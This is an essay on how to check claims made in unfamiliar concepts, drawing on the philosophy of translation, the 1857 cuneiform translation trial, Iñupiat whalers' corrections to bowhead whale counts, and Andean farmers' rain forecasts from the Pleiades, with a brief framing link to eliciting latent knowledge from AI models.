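# Verifying knowledge expressed in unfamiliar concepts, and what it teaches about overseeing advanced AI

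## The problem of checking a knower who uses other concepts

People often have to decide whether to rely on someone who describes the world in terms they do not share. A fisherman may sort birds in a way that no zoologist does and still know things about those birds that the zoologist does not. People ordinarily check a claim by restating it in familiar words and then looking for evidence, but they may be unable to restate a claim that uses unfamiliar concepts. It is then unclear what they can do besides trust the claim or dismiss it. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem, because a model that learns from data forms internal concepts that no programmer chose and that may match no word in any human language. AI safety researchers study part of this problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", where latent knowledge is information that is present in a model's internal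 states but may be missing from its answers.

### Ontologies that match only in part

An *ontology* is the set of things and kinds of thing that a person, a tradition or a model uses to describe the world. Merrill (2011), in *Ontology, Ontologies, and Science*, describes the philosopher's contribution to science as a set of categories, their names, and the relations that order them, so an ontology is more than a list of names. A *knowledge system* is the wider set of claims, concepts and practices that a community or a machine uses together. Judging a claim from another ontology requires a *mapping*, a rule that pairs concepts of one ontology with concepts of the other. A mapping may be partial or wrong.

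Ludwig and El-Hani (2020), in *Philosophy of Ethnobiology*, report that people in two fishing villages on the coast of Bahia, Brazil, recognise two kinds of sandpiper, small and large. Zoologists divide the same birds into at least eleven species, six of them under the small kind and five under the large. Translating "small sandpiper" into zoological terms therefore splits it into six species, which merge again when translated back. Other names match exactly. The bird that villagers call *gacici* is the zoologists' rufous crab-hawk. This situation, in which some concepts of two ontologies correspond and others do not, is *partial overlap*.

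A split can make a test misleading. Suppose the fishermen told a visiting ornithologist that small sandpipers had become scarce, and the ornithologist matched "small sandpiper" to a single species, counted that species, and found plenty. The count would be accurate, but the fishermen could still be right.

### Quine, Kuhn and Davidson

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave the most radical reason for distrusting any mapping. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Further trials seem to support the guess, since the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and dissents when none is. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not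 help, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but this requires a translation of "is the same as", and someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can translate that phrase as "belongs with". Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet contradict one another. He added that no further fact makes one manual the right one, a stronger claim than that the linguist lacks evidence.

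Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that the way words combine narrows the choice of translation. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should accept "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with one white foot, and they presumably would not. A follower of Quine can answer by changing the translation of "white" as well, though this makes the manual ever more contorted. The dispute about reference may never end, but it matters much less for checking claims than it first appears. The rival manuals give the same predictions about when people will say "gavagai", so hunters who use any of them will find the same rabbits. We can still test those predictions, but a run of good ones cannot settle what the speaker was talking about.

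Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, based his doubts on historical cases. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called the theories on either side of a scientific revolution *incommensurable*. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, measures both exactly. Ptolemaic astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets, but not the earth. Copernicans counted the earth as a planet, but not the sun, and reclassified the moon as a satellite. A Copernican could not simply deny the Ptolemaic sentence "the planets circle the earth", because the two schools used "planet" for different sets of bodies. Kuhn later narrowed the thesis. He said the problem is concentrated in small clusters of terms that people learn together, and that a historian who cannot translate "phlogiston" word for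 word can still learn to use it as eighteenth-century chemists did.

Incommensurable things can still be compared. Geometers can compare the side and the diagonal of a square to any number of decimal places, and astronomers of both schools could predict where Mars would be on a given night and then check. Kuhn's harder point is that rival schools may also disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. When they do, a shared observation will settle only part of the argument.

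Donald Davidson thought the idea of wholly separate conceptual schemes made no sense. "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) treats having a scheme as having a language, so an utterly alien scheme would be a language nobody could translate into ours. To count it as a scheme, we would have to suppose that its sentences were largely true yet untranslatable. Drawing on the logician Alfred Tarski, Davidson argued that our grasp of truth in a foreign language depends on sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", which already contain a translation. Without a translation, "true but untranslatable" has no clear content. When translation fails only in part, disagreements can show up, but only against a background of shared belief, because an interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most plain matters in order to work out what any of their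 words mean.

Davidson's argument is weakest in the step from "a language" to "translatable by us". Thomas Nagel pointed out in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that someone with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand general relativity, and that it would be absurd for that person to conclude that physicists have no such concept. The argument therefore does not guarantee that every checker can grasp every concept. It does give a checker a starting point, because if the checker can recognise a body of talk as knowledge of anything, some of it must already make sense to them.

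### The middle position

Ludwig and El-Hani build on that point. They accept that disagreement is intelligible only where people agree about a good deal. They reject both the hope that traditional and academic knowledge will fit together neatly and the claim that the two belong to separate worlds. They picture two knowledge systems as overlapping circles, with shared assumptions about ontology, methods and values in the overlap and each system's own assumptions outside it. Many outsiders can partly follow even the view of the Runa of Ecuador that forests are thinking agents. Beliefs about shamans who change into other beings may have less in common with outsiders' assumptions.

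Ludwig (2016) argues in *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge* that ontologies overlap because some properties come in clusters that people anywhere can discover. Jaguars share bones, fur patterns and hunting habits, so Tzeltal Maya speakers who say *balam* and zoologists who say *Panthera onca* pick out the same animal, though each group may know things about it that the other does not. Combining their knowledge can support inferences that neither group could draw alone. In Hudson Bay, for instance, Inuit knew where eider ducks spent the winter, in pockets of open water among the ice. Biologists who surveyed the ducks with Inuit help documented a 75 percent population decline that, as the researchers acknowledged, Western science would have missed.

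That success depended on both parties referring to the same ducks. The overlapping circles describe such cases well, but they don't show in advance which concepts the two parties share. They also make assumptions look like separate items that a tester can sort one at a time, while Kuhn's clusters suggest that some assumptions occur only in groups.

A broader objection is political. Agrawal (1995), in *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the dichotomy misleads people who want to use indigenous knowledge in development, and called for greater autonomy for the peoples concerned. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, whose criticism Ludwig and El-Hani take up, noticed that testing usually requires holders of traditional knowledge to satisfy academic criteria without requiring academic research to satisfy theirs. This is a matter of fairness, and it also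 biases the results. Testers who examine only what fits their own categories will learn little about the rest, and may mistake the lack of results for a negative finding.

### The cuneiform trial of 1857

Victorian scholars trying to read Akkadian faced an extreme form of the problem, because every native speaker had been dead for many centuries. Akkadian, the language of Assyria and Babylon, survived only in cuneiform, a script of wedge-shaped marks. By the 1850s Edward Hincks, a clergyman in Ireland, and Henry Rawlinson, a soldier and diplomat, said that they could read it. Sceptics objected most to their claim that many signs had several possible sounds. One critic calculated that on this theory the eight signs Hincks read as "Nebuchadnezzar" could be read in 393,216 ways, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World’s Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved*.

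William Henry Fox Talbot, better known as an inventor of photography, proposed a test. Rawlinson was preparing a translation of a long inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I, who reigned around 1100 BC. Talbot saw that if other scholars endorsed it after publication, doubters would attribute their agreement to Rawlinson's authority. So in March 1857 he sent the Royal Asiatic Society his own translation in a sealed packet, as the Society recorded in *Comparative Translations* (1861). The Society then invited Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar working for the French government, to send sealed translations of the same text. Rawlinson translated the whole inscription, and Talbot translated all but the passages he found obscure. Hincks received his copy late and translated 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert worked from his own defective copy and translated 21.

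In May a committee opened the packets and compared the translations. Its members did not read Akkadian, but the comparison did not require it. They found that the versions agreed on the general sense of most paragraphs, agreed closely on numbers, and sometimes matched word for word. Rawlinson's and Hincks's versions were the closest to each other. Where versions diverged badly, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful, which is a good sign in any expert. Horace Hayman Wilson, who reported separately, thought the trial had established the sounds of the signs "almost definitively", but that the meaning of many words was still open.

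Scholars can check the translators' work against modern editions. In a passage about a royal hunt, Rawlinson had the king kill ten wild buffaloes and capture four, Hincks had him kill four elephants and capture four, and Talbot left the animal's name untranslated. In Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, an online scholarly edition, the king kills ten elephants and captures four. Hincks alone identified the animal correctly, while Rawlinson had the right number killed. Elsewhere, Rawlinson's "300 fugitive heretics" is closer to the modern "300 families, rebels" than Hincks's 300 female slaves. Readers could at least tell from the disagreements where to be careful.

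When the translators made the same mistake, comparing their versions did not reveal it. A country that the king conquered appears as Comukha in Rawlinson, Kummikhi in Talbot, Qummukh in Hincks and Dummukh in Oppert. The editors at Oracc read Katmuḫi. None of the four men has the *t*, most likely because they all had the same wrong value for the first sign, though a comparison of spellings cannot prove this. Smithsonian magazine uses the sentence containing this name to show how strikingly the four versions agreed.

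The sealed packets prevented anyone from copying a translation that spring, but the translators had already been borrowing from one another for ten years. Cathcart (2011), in *The Earliest Contributions to the Decipherment of Sumerian and Akkadian*, traces how the decipherers first obtained sounds for the signs by comparing proper names in inscriptions that repeated one text in several languages. In 1846 Hincks drew up 76 values, 23 of which a later historian judged entirely correct. Rawlinson wrote that year that one of Hincks's discoveries had helped him more than his own find, the rock inscription at Behistun. In 1854 a British Museum curator sent Rawlinson twelve pages from Hincks's private notebooks without permission. Whether Rawlinson used them is unknown, but the two men's versions were the closest pair in the trial. Wilson recognized the problem of borrowing at the time. Three translators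 had read a list of 39 country names almost identically, and he attributed this partly to their use of values that Rawlinson and Hincks had already proposed.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each translator misreads a given sign one time in five, and a misreading is equally likely to be any of six wrong values. Two translators who work out the sign separately will make the same mistake with probability 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/6, or once in 150 signs. If both instead copy the value from a list that is wrong one time in five, they will make the same mistake one time in five. With four translators, the chance that all make the same mistake falls to one in 135,000 if they work separately, but stays at one in five if they share the list.

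So the trial gave strong evidence that the decipherers were not making things up, since four people inventing translations would hardly have arrived at the same campaigns, temples and tribute. It could not expose an error that all four had inherited. The examiners knew their task was narrow, and Henry Hart Milman and George Grote, who signed the joint report, declined to judge the methods behind the decipherment. But the *Athenaeum*, a leading weekly, thought the matter ought to be "definitively at rest", and Torres Torres (2007), in *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme*, writes that the comparison showed the method of Hincks and Rawlinson to be correct. The method was largely sound, but the comparison alone did not show this.

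### Two errors and five kinds of check

A tester can make two kinds of mistake. *False dismissal* is rejecting a sound claim or practice. Sceptics made this mistake in the 1850s when, as Torres Torres describes, they argued that the decipherment must be false because the Assyrians themselves could never have read a script whose signs changed their sounds. They assumed that Assyrian writing had to fit their own idea of writing. *False endorsement* is accepting an unsound claim or practice, or accepting more than the test showed. Accepting too much is a risk because a sound core can come with a good deal of untested material. Stricter standards of proof reduce false endorsements but generally produce more false dismissals, so the right standard depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

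An *outcome check* tests whether a prediction comes true or a practice produces its expected result. It requires agreement only on what counts as success. For example, fishermen in Brazil say that when the crab-hawk calls, the tide has turned, and they go to collect their catch. A researcher could compare the calls with a tide table without knowing why the bird calls. The researcher would also need to compare the hawk's record with chance. Tides turn about every six hours, so random calls would fall within an hour of a turn about a third of the time. A good record on this coast would not show that the rule holds on another, or that the fishermen's explanation of it is right.

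A *component check* takes one part out of a knowledge system and tests it alone, in the tester's own terms. A chemist might extract a single compound from a village remedy and try it on infected mice. Success would show that the compound has some effect, but it wouldn't test the other ingredients or the villagers' theory of illness. Failure is harder to interpret, because the compound may work only alongside another that the chemist discarded, or only when the plant is prepared in a particular way.

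In a *mechanism check*, the tester looks for an explanation, in the tester's own terms, of why a claim holds or a practice works. Ludwig and El-Hani suggest that the crab-hawk may call at the turn of the tide to tell a hunting partner that crabs are available. If observation confirmed this, the tester would have a reason, which a record of calls alone could not provide, to expect the rule to hold wherever the hawks hunt crabs in pairs. But people can invent plausible mechanisms for things that do not happen, so the outcome needs its own test. Failure to find a mechanism is also weak evidence against a practice, since many practices worked long before anyone could explain them.

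A *learning check* instead moves the tester towards the unfamiliar concept. Someone teaches the concept to an outsider and then sees whether the outsider can apply it to new cases. Villagers could train a student to tell small sandpipers from large ones and then mark the student's answers on birds the student had never seen. A good score would show that the concept is stable and teachable, even if nobody can define it in zoological terms. It would not show that any particular claim about small sandpipers is true, since people can also learn to cast horoscopes consistently. The trial of 1857 was partly a learning check, since Talbot had learned sign values that others had worked out and applied them to a fresh text, though no Assyrian was left to mark his answers.

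Mathematics allows a *formal check*, in which a computer program confirms that each step of a proof follows from stated axioms and definitions. The person running the program need not understand the proof. If the program is sound, this check comes closer to certainty than any of the others, but it covers only what someone has written in the program's formal language. People still have to read the definitions and judge whether they capture what mathematicians meant. If someone has defined "prime number" so that 1 counts as prime, the program will accept a valid proof about the wrong set of numbers.

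## Iñupiat hunters and the count of bowhead whales

In 1977 Iñupiat whalers on the north coast of Alaska disagreed with government biologists about how many bowhead whales there were. The bowhead is a large baleen whale that winters in the Bering Sea and swims past Point Barrow each spring on its way to the Beaufort Sea. It follows *leads*, channels of open water in the sea ice, and the whalers hunt it from the ice edge. Both sides used "bowhead" for nearly the same animals, and both knew what it would mean for a count to be too low. Testing the whalers' claims therefore took almost no translation, but someone had to treat the whalers as a serious source.

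### The count of 1977

That spring, biologists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) stood on the ice near Barrow, now Utqiaġvik, and counted passing whales. For most of the season, fog, closed leads, unstable ice and a shortage of observers kept them from watching. Braham, Krogman and Carroll (1984), in *Bowhead and White Whale Migration, Distribution, and Abundance*, report that the team watched for 395 hours out of 1,104 and saw 327 whales. Scaling each day's rate up to 24 hours gave 715 whales.

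From this work, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) concluded that fewer than 1,000 bowheads remained in these seas. The hunt also looked wasteful because, according to NOAA's *A Special Report to the International Whaling Commission* (1978), whalers landed 26 whales in spring 1977 but struck and lost another 82. The IWC withdrew the exemption that had allowed Alaska Native villages to hunt bowheads, which left them with no quota for 1978. At a special meeting in December 1977, it allowed them to land 12 whales or strike 18, whichever came first.

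The figure of 715 was a poor guide to the size of the population. Braham and colleagues later wrote that they had not meant their figures for 1976 to 1978 as total population estimates, although the US commissioner presented the 1978 figure to the IWC as one. In 1978 NOAA put two observers on each watch instead of one, stationed them on an ice ridge almost 12 metres above the sea, and covered 87 percent of the hours. These changes alone raised its estimate to 2,264, before anyone had allowed for whales beyond the observers' view.

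Whalers helped produce that estimate. When the lead partly closed in front of the main camp, they kept counting where it was open farther south. In 67 and a half hours of watching, they counted 368 of the 1,907 whales in the uncorrected total. NOAA used these counts, but it did not yet accept what the whalers said about whales that nobody could see.

### Whales under the ice

NOAA and the IWC believed that the migration stopped when the leads closed, according to *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*, from the North Slope Borough, the region's local government. In 1977 the lead near Barrow was closed for six days in late April and three in early May. If the whales were waiting to the south on those days, observers missed none by not counting.

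Senior whaling captains told the biologists that this was wrong. They said some whales swam under the ice and others passed too far offshore to be seen from the ice edge. One of these captains was Harry Brower Sr., who had learned to hunt from his uncles and worked as a carpenter at the Naval Arctic Research Laboratory in Barrow. Project Jukebox, an oral history archive at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, records that he helped visiting scientists for more than thirty years. "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting," he said. Tom Albert, a scientist who worked with Brower, published the remark in a 2001 chapter on Brower's influence on the borough's whale research.

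NOAA had some evidence for its count. In May 1978 its aircraft flew 1,230 miles over leads farther offshore and saw no whales, while flights along the nearshore lead found 161. NOAA concluded that "essentially all" migrating bowheads passed within view of the camps. Aircraft and ice observers also reported similar numbers when they watched the same water together. But NOAA acknowledged that this agreement meant either that the observers were seeing nearly every whale or that both methods were biased in the same direction. A whale can push up thin ice with the top of its skull and breathe through the hole, and an air crew can easily miss it.

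### Listening for the missing whales

The Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, which whalers had formed in 1977, took over the census in 1981, and the borough took over a year later.

Observers first stand on a perch, a high point near the ice edge, and scan the lead, a channel of open water in the ice. They fix each whale's position with a theodolite, a surveying instrument, and plot it to avoid counting the same animal twice. If they cannot tell whether a whale is new, they count it as half a whale. In some years a second team on another perch recorded whales the first team missed, which let statisticians estimate the chance of seeing a whale at a given distance. Statisticians also estimate how many whales passed when no one was watching, using counts from before and after each gap. The result is an estimate of how many whales passed within 4 kilometres, about as far as observers can reliably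 see them.

Analysts use hydrophones, or underwater microphones, to account for whales that pass beyond the observers' range. North Slope Borough's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census* describes a line of them along the edge of the lead, recording day and night. Sound travels about 1.4 kilometres a second in cold seawater, so if a call reaches one hydrophone a second before another, the whale is about 1.4 kilometres closer to the first. This delay places the whale somewhere on a curve, and a third hydrophone gives a second curve that crosses the first at the whale's position. Analysts then calculate what share of the calls came from within 4 kilometres and divide the visual estimate by that share. If the visual estimate is 7,000 whales and 70 percent of the calls came from within 4 kilometres, the estimated total is 10,000.

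The borough dates this acoustic work to 1984. *Updated 1978-2001 abundance estimates and their correlations* (Zeh and Punt, 2005) lists some monitoring in 1982 and treats the 1984 data as useless for the correction, because heavy ice had ruined the visual count and may have moved the whales. Good data began in 1985. The hydrophones picked up whales travelling under the sea ice, some of them 20 kilometres from its edge. The captains were right about the route, so the earlier refusal to correct for it was a false dismissal.

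The correction assumes that distant whales call about as often as near ones. If whales under heavy ice called more often, the correction would overestimate their numbers. Aerial surveys in four seasons separately measured the offshore share, and these later flights found whales beyond 4 kilometres.

### How large the correction was

The borough reports that the estimates "essentially doubled" as a result. But Craig George, a biologist who worked on the census for decades, said in Anchorage Daily News' *Sharing traditional knowledge, Inupiat hunters advance whale science* that the count went up by 40 to 50 percent. The census papers suggest that the two figures describe different things.

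Zeh and Punt estimated that on average 70.1 percent of the whales pass within visual range. Dividing an estimate by 0.701 raises it by 43 percent, so George's figure fits the correction for whales too far out to see. But the share changes with the ice. The variation Zeh and Punt found implies that the share is between 54 and 92 percent in about two years out of three, which would mean a correction of 9 to 87 percent.

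The estimate for the 1978 migration more than doubled once analysts had made every correction. NOAA first put it at 2,264 whales, and NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024) gives a recalculated figure of 4,765. Nobody measured the offshore share in 1978, so the calculation uses the average share, under which about 3,340 of those whales would have passed within range of the observers. The rise from 2,264 to 3,340 came from better allowances for whales that observers overlooked and for hours without a watch, and the rest of the increase came from including whales that passed out of sight.

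| Year | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 715 | Ice watch, 36 percent of hours |
| 1978 | 2,264 | Ice watch, as first reported |
| 1978 | 4,765 | Same season, recalculated |
| 1993 | 8,167 | Ice watch and hydrophones |
| 2001 | 10,545 | Ice watch and hydrophones |
| 2011 | 16,820 | Ice watch and hydrophones |
| 2019 | 14,025 | Ice watch, no hydrophones |
| 2019 | 17,175 | Aerial survey |

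The estimates increased after 1978 mostly because the population grew, by about 3.7 percent a year up to 2011. Some accounts overlook this growth. *What Tradition Teaches* (2010) reports that hunters put the population at 7,000 when scientists counted fewer than 1,000, and treats a 1991 estimate of 8,000 as confirmation of the hunters' number. At the growth rate Zeh and Punt report, 8,000 whales in 1991 implies about 5,000 in 1977. The hunters' number was probably too high, but it falls within the margin of error for 1978, roughly 2,700 to 8,500, and the IWC's number was much further off.

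The latest completed estimates are for 2019, and NOAA Fisheries averages them to 15,229 whales. Observers counted from the ice again in 2025, and John Citta, who led the work, said in KTOO's *Scientists and Inupiaq hunters count bowhead whales* (2025) that the final figure might be around 20,000 or more. North Slope Borough's *Towline Newsletter Winter 2025* (2025) reports that an aerial survey that summer counted about as many whales as in 2019, and that a new estimate was expected in 2026 or 2027.

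### An informant with a stake

The hunters badly wanted a higher count. Brower complained about poor counting and unfair quotas together. In a booklet from the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission (2007), the captain Arnold Brower Jr. called his own people an "endangered species" and said their culture would die without the hunt.

The whalers' stake in the count made their testimony alone weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they had a 95 percent chance of protesting if the count was far too low and an 80 percent chance if it was right. Their protest would then multiply the odds of an undercount by only about 1.2. But the captains also said where the missing whales were, which the biologists could test. If the captains had been wrong, almost every call would have come from within 4 kilometres, and the correction would have been close to zero.

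The people running the test also had a stake in the result. North Slope Borough's *Ice-Based Census* states that "maintaining the bowhead quota is one of our main goals". Their method still limited how much anyone's wishes could affect the result, because they calculated the whales' positions from differences in arrival time, which other analysts can recalculate from the recordings. Outsiders also examined the work. The statistician Justin Cooke criticised an earlier way of combining the data, and Zeh and Punt, at the University of Washington, used his improved model.

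Researchers also photographed whales from the air, which gave them a check that did not depend on the perch or the hydrophones. They worked out how many of the whales in new pictures they had seen before. The fewer they recognised, the larger the population must be. This method gave between 4,719 and 7,331 whales for 1986. The ice counts gave 5,762 for 1985, 8,917 for 1986 and 5,298 for 1987, and a whale population could not change that much from year to year. Neither method was precise, but both ruled out a population of under 1,000.

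The 2019 census is a harder case. *Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whale (Balaena mysticetus) abundance estimate* (Givens, George and colleagues, 2021) gave a figure of 12,505, well below that for 2011, even though three of its four authors worked for the borough. The team had no hydrophones in 2019, so they predicted the offshore share from past seasons. They then argued that the true number was higher, partly because hunters reported whales passing unusually far out. A follow-up paper, *Correcting the 2019 survey abundance of Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whales*, added 12 percent because the noise of hunters' motorboats had probably driven whales away from the perch. A sceptic could fairly object that these arguments all push the count upwards. The best answer is the aerial survey, which two federal agencies helped to fund and which gave an even higher estimate.

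### Other things the hunters said

In *Traditional Knowledge, Science and Bowhead Whales*, George, Brower and colleagues list thirteen claims made by hunters and mark eleven as verified. The claims were not a random sample, so this proportion does not show how often hunters' claims are correct, but some of the individual results are striking.

Hunters said the spring migration came in three "schools". Measurements from aerial photographs showed that young whales mostly come first, then middle-sized ones, and then mature females with calves. Hunters also said noise from seismic surveys, which use loud pulses of sound to look for oil, drove migrating whales off course. Early studies around survey ships did not support this claim, but later studies with much more effort did. The hunters had a stake in this answer too, since the noise made whales harder to hunt.

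The hunters said that bowheads could smell smoke, so they allowed no burning near their camps. Scientists at the time thought the whales had no sense of smell. The anatomist Hans Thewissen opened a skull and found olfactory bulbs, the part of the brain that processes smells. About half of the whale's smell-receptor genes also appear to work. This mechanism check makes the hunters' claim believable, but it does not show that smoke drives whales away, so the "yes" in the list goes slightly beyond the anatomical evidence.

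People in Point Hope told of seeing the same whale over generations, and hunters said bowheads lived for two or three human lifetimes. In 2007 whalers at Barrow landed a bowhead carrying a piece of an explosive lance with an 1879 patent. Someone could have fired the lance years after it was made, so the fragment does not date the wound exactly. George and other researchers had already found stronger evidence in 1999, when they used chemical changes in the eye lens to estimate that four whales were over 100 years old.

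Whalers distinguished the *ingutuk*, a small, fat whale, from other bowheads. In May 1978 Barrow crews landed one whale more than their quota, and some leaders argued that two of the catch were ingutuks and did not count. The US commissioner accepted that this was "an honest dispute as to fact" but ruled that every whale in the herd was a bowhead. Later genetic work found no separate species, but body measurements confirmed a physical difference, which the biologists attribute to a phase of growth. It is unclear how closely the whalers' idea of a different whale ever resembled the zoologists' idea. Another of the whalers' claims, that bowheads give birth on the sea ice, remains unconfirmed, as aerial surveys have found no sign of it.

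Whalers also say that a whale gives itself to a worthy hunter. Brewster took the title of her oral biography of Harry Brower Sr., *The Whales, They Give Themselves*, from this idea, but it is absent from the list of thirteen claims and from the census calculations. A researcher could compare crews' catches with their reputations, but a crew may gain a good reputation because of its catch. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the whale had chosen the hunter. So biologists kept what hunters knew about routes, timing and bodies, and left out the relationship between whale and hunter through which whalers understood that knowledge. Whalers traditionally return the skull to the sea so that the whale's spirit can go back to the water, but they donated skulls to Thewissen, who needed them to find out whether bowheads can smell.

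## Andean farmers who forecast rain from the Pleiades

Farmers in the high Andes of Peru and Bolivia forecast a season's rain from the look of the Pleiades, a star cluster in the constellation Taurus. Biologists and Iñupiat whalers had agreed that their dispute was about whales, but meteorologists had no obvious reason to think that the Pleiades and rain were connected. In late June, around the southern winter solstice, the cluster stands low in the north-east shortly before dawn, and groups of villagers climb the mountains at night to see it.

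The farmers judge how bright the Pleiades are, how large the cluster looks, when it first appears and where its brightest star stands among the others. If the cluster is big and bright, they expect plentiful rain and plant their potatoes at the usual time. If it is small and dim, they expect late, sparse rains and delay planting by several weeks. *Etnoclimatología de los Andes* (Orlove, Chiang and Cane, 2004) collects descriptions of the practice from twelve villages. In ten, farmers changed the planting date because of the forecast, and the descriptions of the other two were not detailed enough to tell.

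The planting date matters because potatoes sprout poorly in dry soil, and a late crop is more at risk from frost. Households cannot easily choose the date alone, because families graze their animals on fallow land and must move the herds off before anyone plants. A village may therefore need to coordinate thousands of fields.

### Notes in a drawer

Benjamin Orlove, an anthropologist, first encountered the practice in 1973, when he joined a group of farmers on a hilltop during his doctoral fieldwork in Peru. He wrote an article about how the festival of San Juan, on 24 June, brings such groups together, but paid no attention to whether the forecasts came true, and his notes stayed in a desk drawer. Mark Cane, a climatologist who had helped devise the modern method of forecasting El Niño, heard about the practice from a guide while on holiday in Peru in the 1990s. The two men had grown up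 six blocks apart in Brooklyn but had lost touch. In 1996 a student suggested that Cane talk to Orlove.

At first they found the idea very implausible. They could not see how the look of the stars could bear on rain months later, or how anyone could remember from one June to the next what the stars had looked like. But Cane told Sternlof (2000), in *Science And Folklore Converge In Andean Weather Forecasts Based On The Stars*, that either the practice was pure mythology or El Niño was involved, because no other weather phenomenon would give signs so far ahead. El Niño is a warming of the eastern equatorial Pacific that recurs every few years and disturbs weather around the world.

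Orlove had treated the forecasts as a custom to explain, so he did not ask whether they were accurate. He never rejected them, but for more than twenty years the effect was much the same as if he had wrongly dismissed them.

### From a warm ocean to dim stars

Nearly everything the farmers look for depends on how clear the air is. Through clear air, an observer can see eleven stars in the cluster instead of six, and the cluster looks about 25 percent wider. The difference in star count also helps with the puzzle about memory, since a number of stars is easier to remember than a degree of brightness.

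Orlove, Chiang and Cane (2000), in *Forecasting Andean rainfall and crop yield from the influence of El Nino*, compared the method with satellite data, farm records and an index of El Niño. In rainfall records from four weather stations for 1962 to 1988, El Niño years were drier, most clearly from December to February. October was also drier in those years, which suggests a late start to the season. Potato yields in the Peruvian department of Puno were lower in El Niño years too.

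The researchers looked for something that dimmed the stars in June and, by elimination, arrived at cirrus clouds more than ten kilometres up, which are too thin to see from the ground. The Pleiades are low in the sky, so their light takes a long slanting path through any such cloud. The researchers also considered Saharan dust, but satellites showed little of it over the Andes, and dust tends to stay in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere. Water vapour and turbulence both increase during El Niño, but their direct effect on starlight is small.

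One satellite record showed more high cloud north-east of the altiplano, the high plateau, in late June of El Niño years, but it did not distinguish thin cirrus from other high cloud. A second instrument could detect very thin cloud by measuring sunlight that had passed through the edge of the atmosphere, but it covered too few places and years. Together, the two records suggested that thin high cloud was the link between El Niño and a dimmer view of the Pleiades. The researchers used an earlier analysis of the second instrument's data, and the low angle at which farmers see the Pleiades, to estimate that El Niño dims the cluster by a factor of 1.1 to 2.5. Farmers would hardly notice a change at the low end of that range, but the faintest stars would disappear at the high end.

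In the explanation that Orlove and colleagues give, the dim stars and the poor rain have a common cause:

1. The eastern Pacific warms, and rising air over the tropical ocean carries more moisture to great heights, where it freezes into thin cirrus.
2. High winds spread this cirrus across the tropics, and in June it dims the Pleiades.
3. In the following rainy season, El Niño makes the high winds over the Andes blow more often from the west. They keep moist Amazonian air from climbing to the altiplano, and less rain falls.

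The first step is the least certain. In 2004 the researchers acknowledged that nobody knew how these clouds form or why El Niño increases them.

### How much forecasting skill they found

This mechanism check gave the practice a plausible physical basis, but the outcome check gave much weaker support. The correlation between high cloud before dawn in late June and rain in the following season was –0.3, so cloud accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in rainfall. Orlove and colleagues equate this with a forecast that is right about 65 percent of the time, against 55 to 60 percent for modern forecasts made equally far ahead. The 65 percent figure holds if cloud and rain each have only two equally common values, such as "high" and "low". If both vary continuously and follow a bell curve, a correlation of this size gives about 60 percent, which is no clear improvement on the modern forecasts.

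At the time, the satellite cloud record covered only 1983 to 1994, according to NASA's *Stars, Clouds, Crops*, so the correlation probably rests on about a dozen seasons. Chance would produce a correlation this strong in the expected direction about one time in six with twelve years of unrelated data.

The calculation also leaves out the farmers' forecasts, since it compares only clouds with rain. The researchers found only five cases in which someone had written down a June forecast and then learned how the harvest turned out, and all five forecasts were right. The last column of the table adds the state of the Pacific during each growing season, from standard temperature records.

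| Village | June | Sign | Harvest, forecast and actual | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicuani | 1973 | Dim | Bad | La Niña |
| Cuyo-cuyo | 1986 | Dim | Bad | El Niño |
| Cuyo-cuyo | 1987 | Bright | Good | El Niño |
| Chayantaka | 1991 | Late | Bad | El Niño |
| Chayantaka | 1992 | Large, bright | Good | Neutral |

If good and bad years are equally common, a guesser would get all five right about 3 percent of the time. But researchers may be more likely to write about a forecast that came true, and a harvest depends on frost and hail as well as rain. Some of the cases also don't fit the physical explanation. The stars should have been bright in 1973, a year of La Niña, the cold opposite of El Niño, and dim in 1987, an El Niño year. The farmers saw the reverse, yet their forecasts were right. They may have been lucky, or the stars may carry information about something besides El Niño.

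Properly checking the forecasts against outcomes would take roughly 70 seasons. That many seasons would give a researcher an 80 percent chance of telling a forecaster who is right 65 percent of the time from a coin toss, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The Nature paper was suitably cautious, concluding that the method "may be based on a simple indicator of El Nino variability". The publicity was bolder. UC Davis' *Andean Farmers Accurately Time Rains, Planting, By The Stars* announced that scientists had validated the farmers' methods, and Sternlof wrote that the farmers had, in effect, been forecasting El Niño for at least 400 years. The long history comes from a text of about 1600 in which people expect abundance when the Pleiades look large. The text shows that the practice is old, but not that the forecasts were right. Readers who believed the publicity risked a false endorsement,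 even if the stars do carry some information.

### What the physical account leaves out

The farmers explain the sign differently. For them, a new year begins around the June solstice, and the Pleiades are among the first things they can observe in it. They think of each year as a distinct unit whose character shows throughout nature, so they find it reasonable that large stars should accompany large harvests. The satellite study accepted that the two go together but gave another reason for it, without testing whether years have a character.

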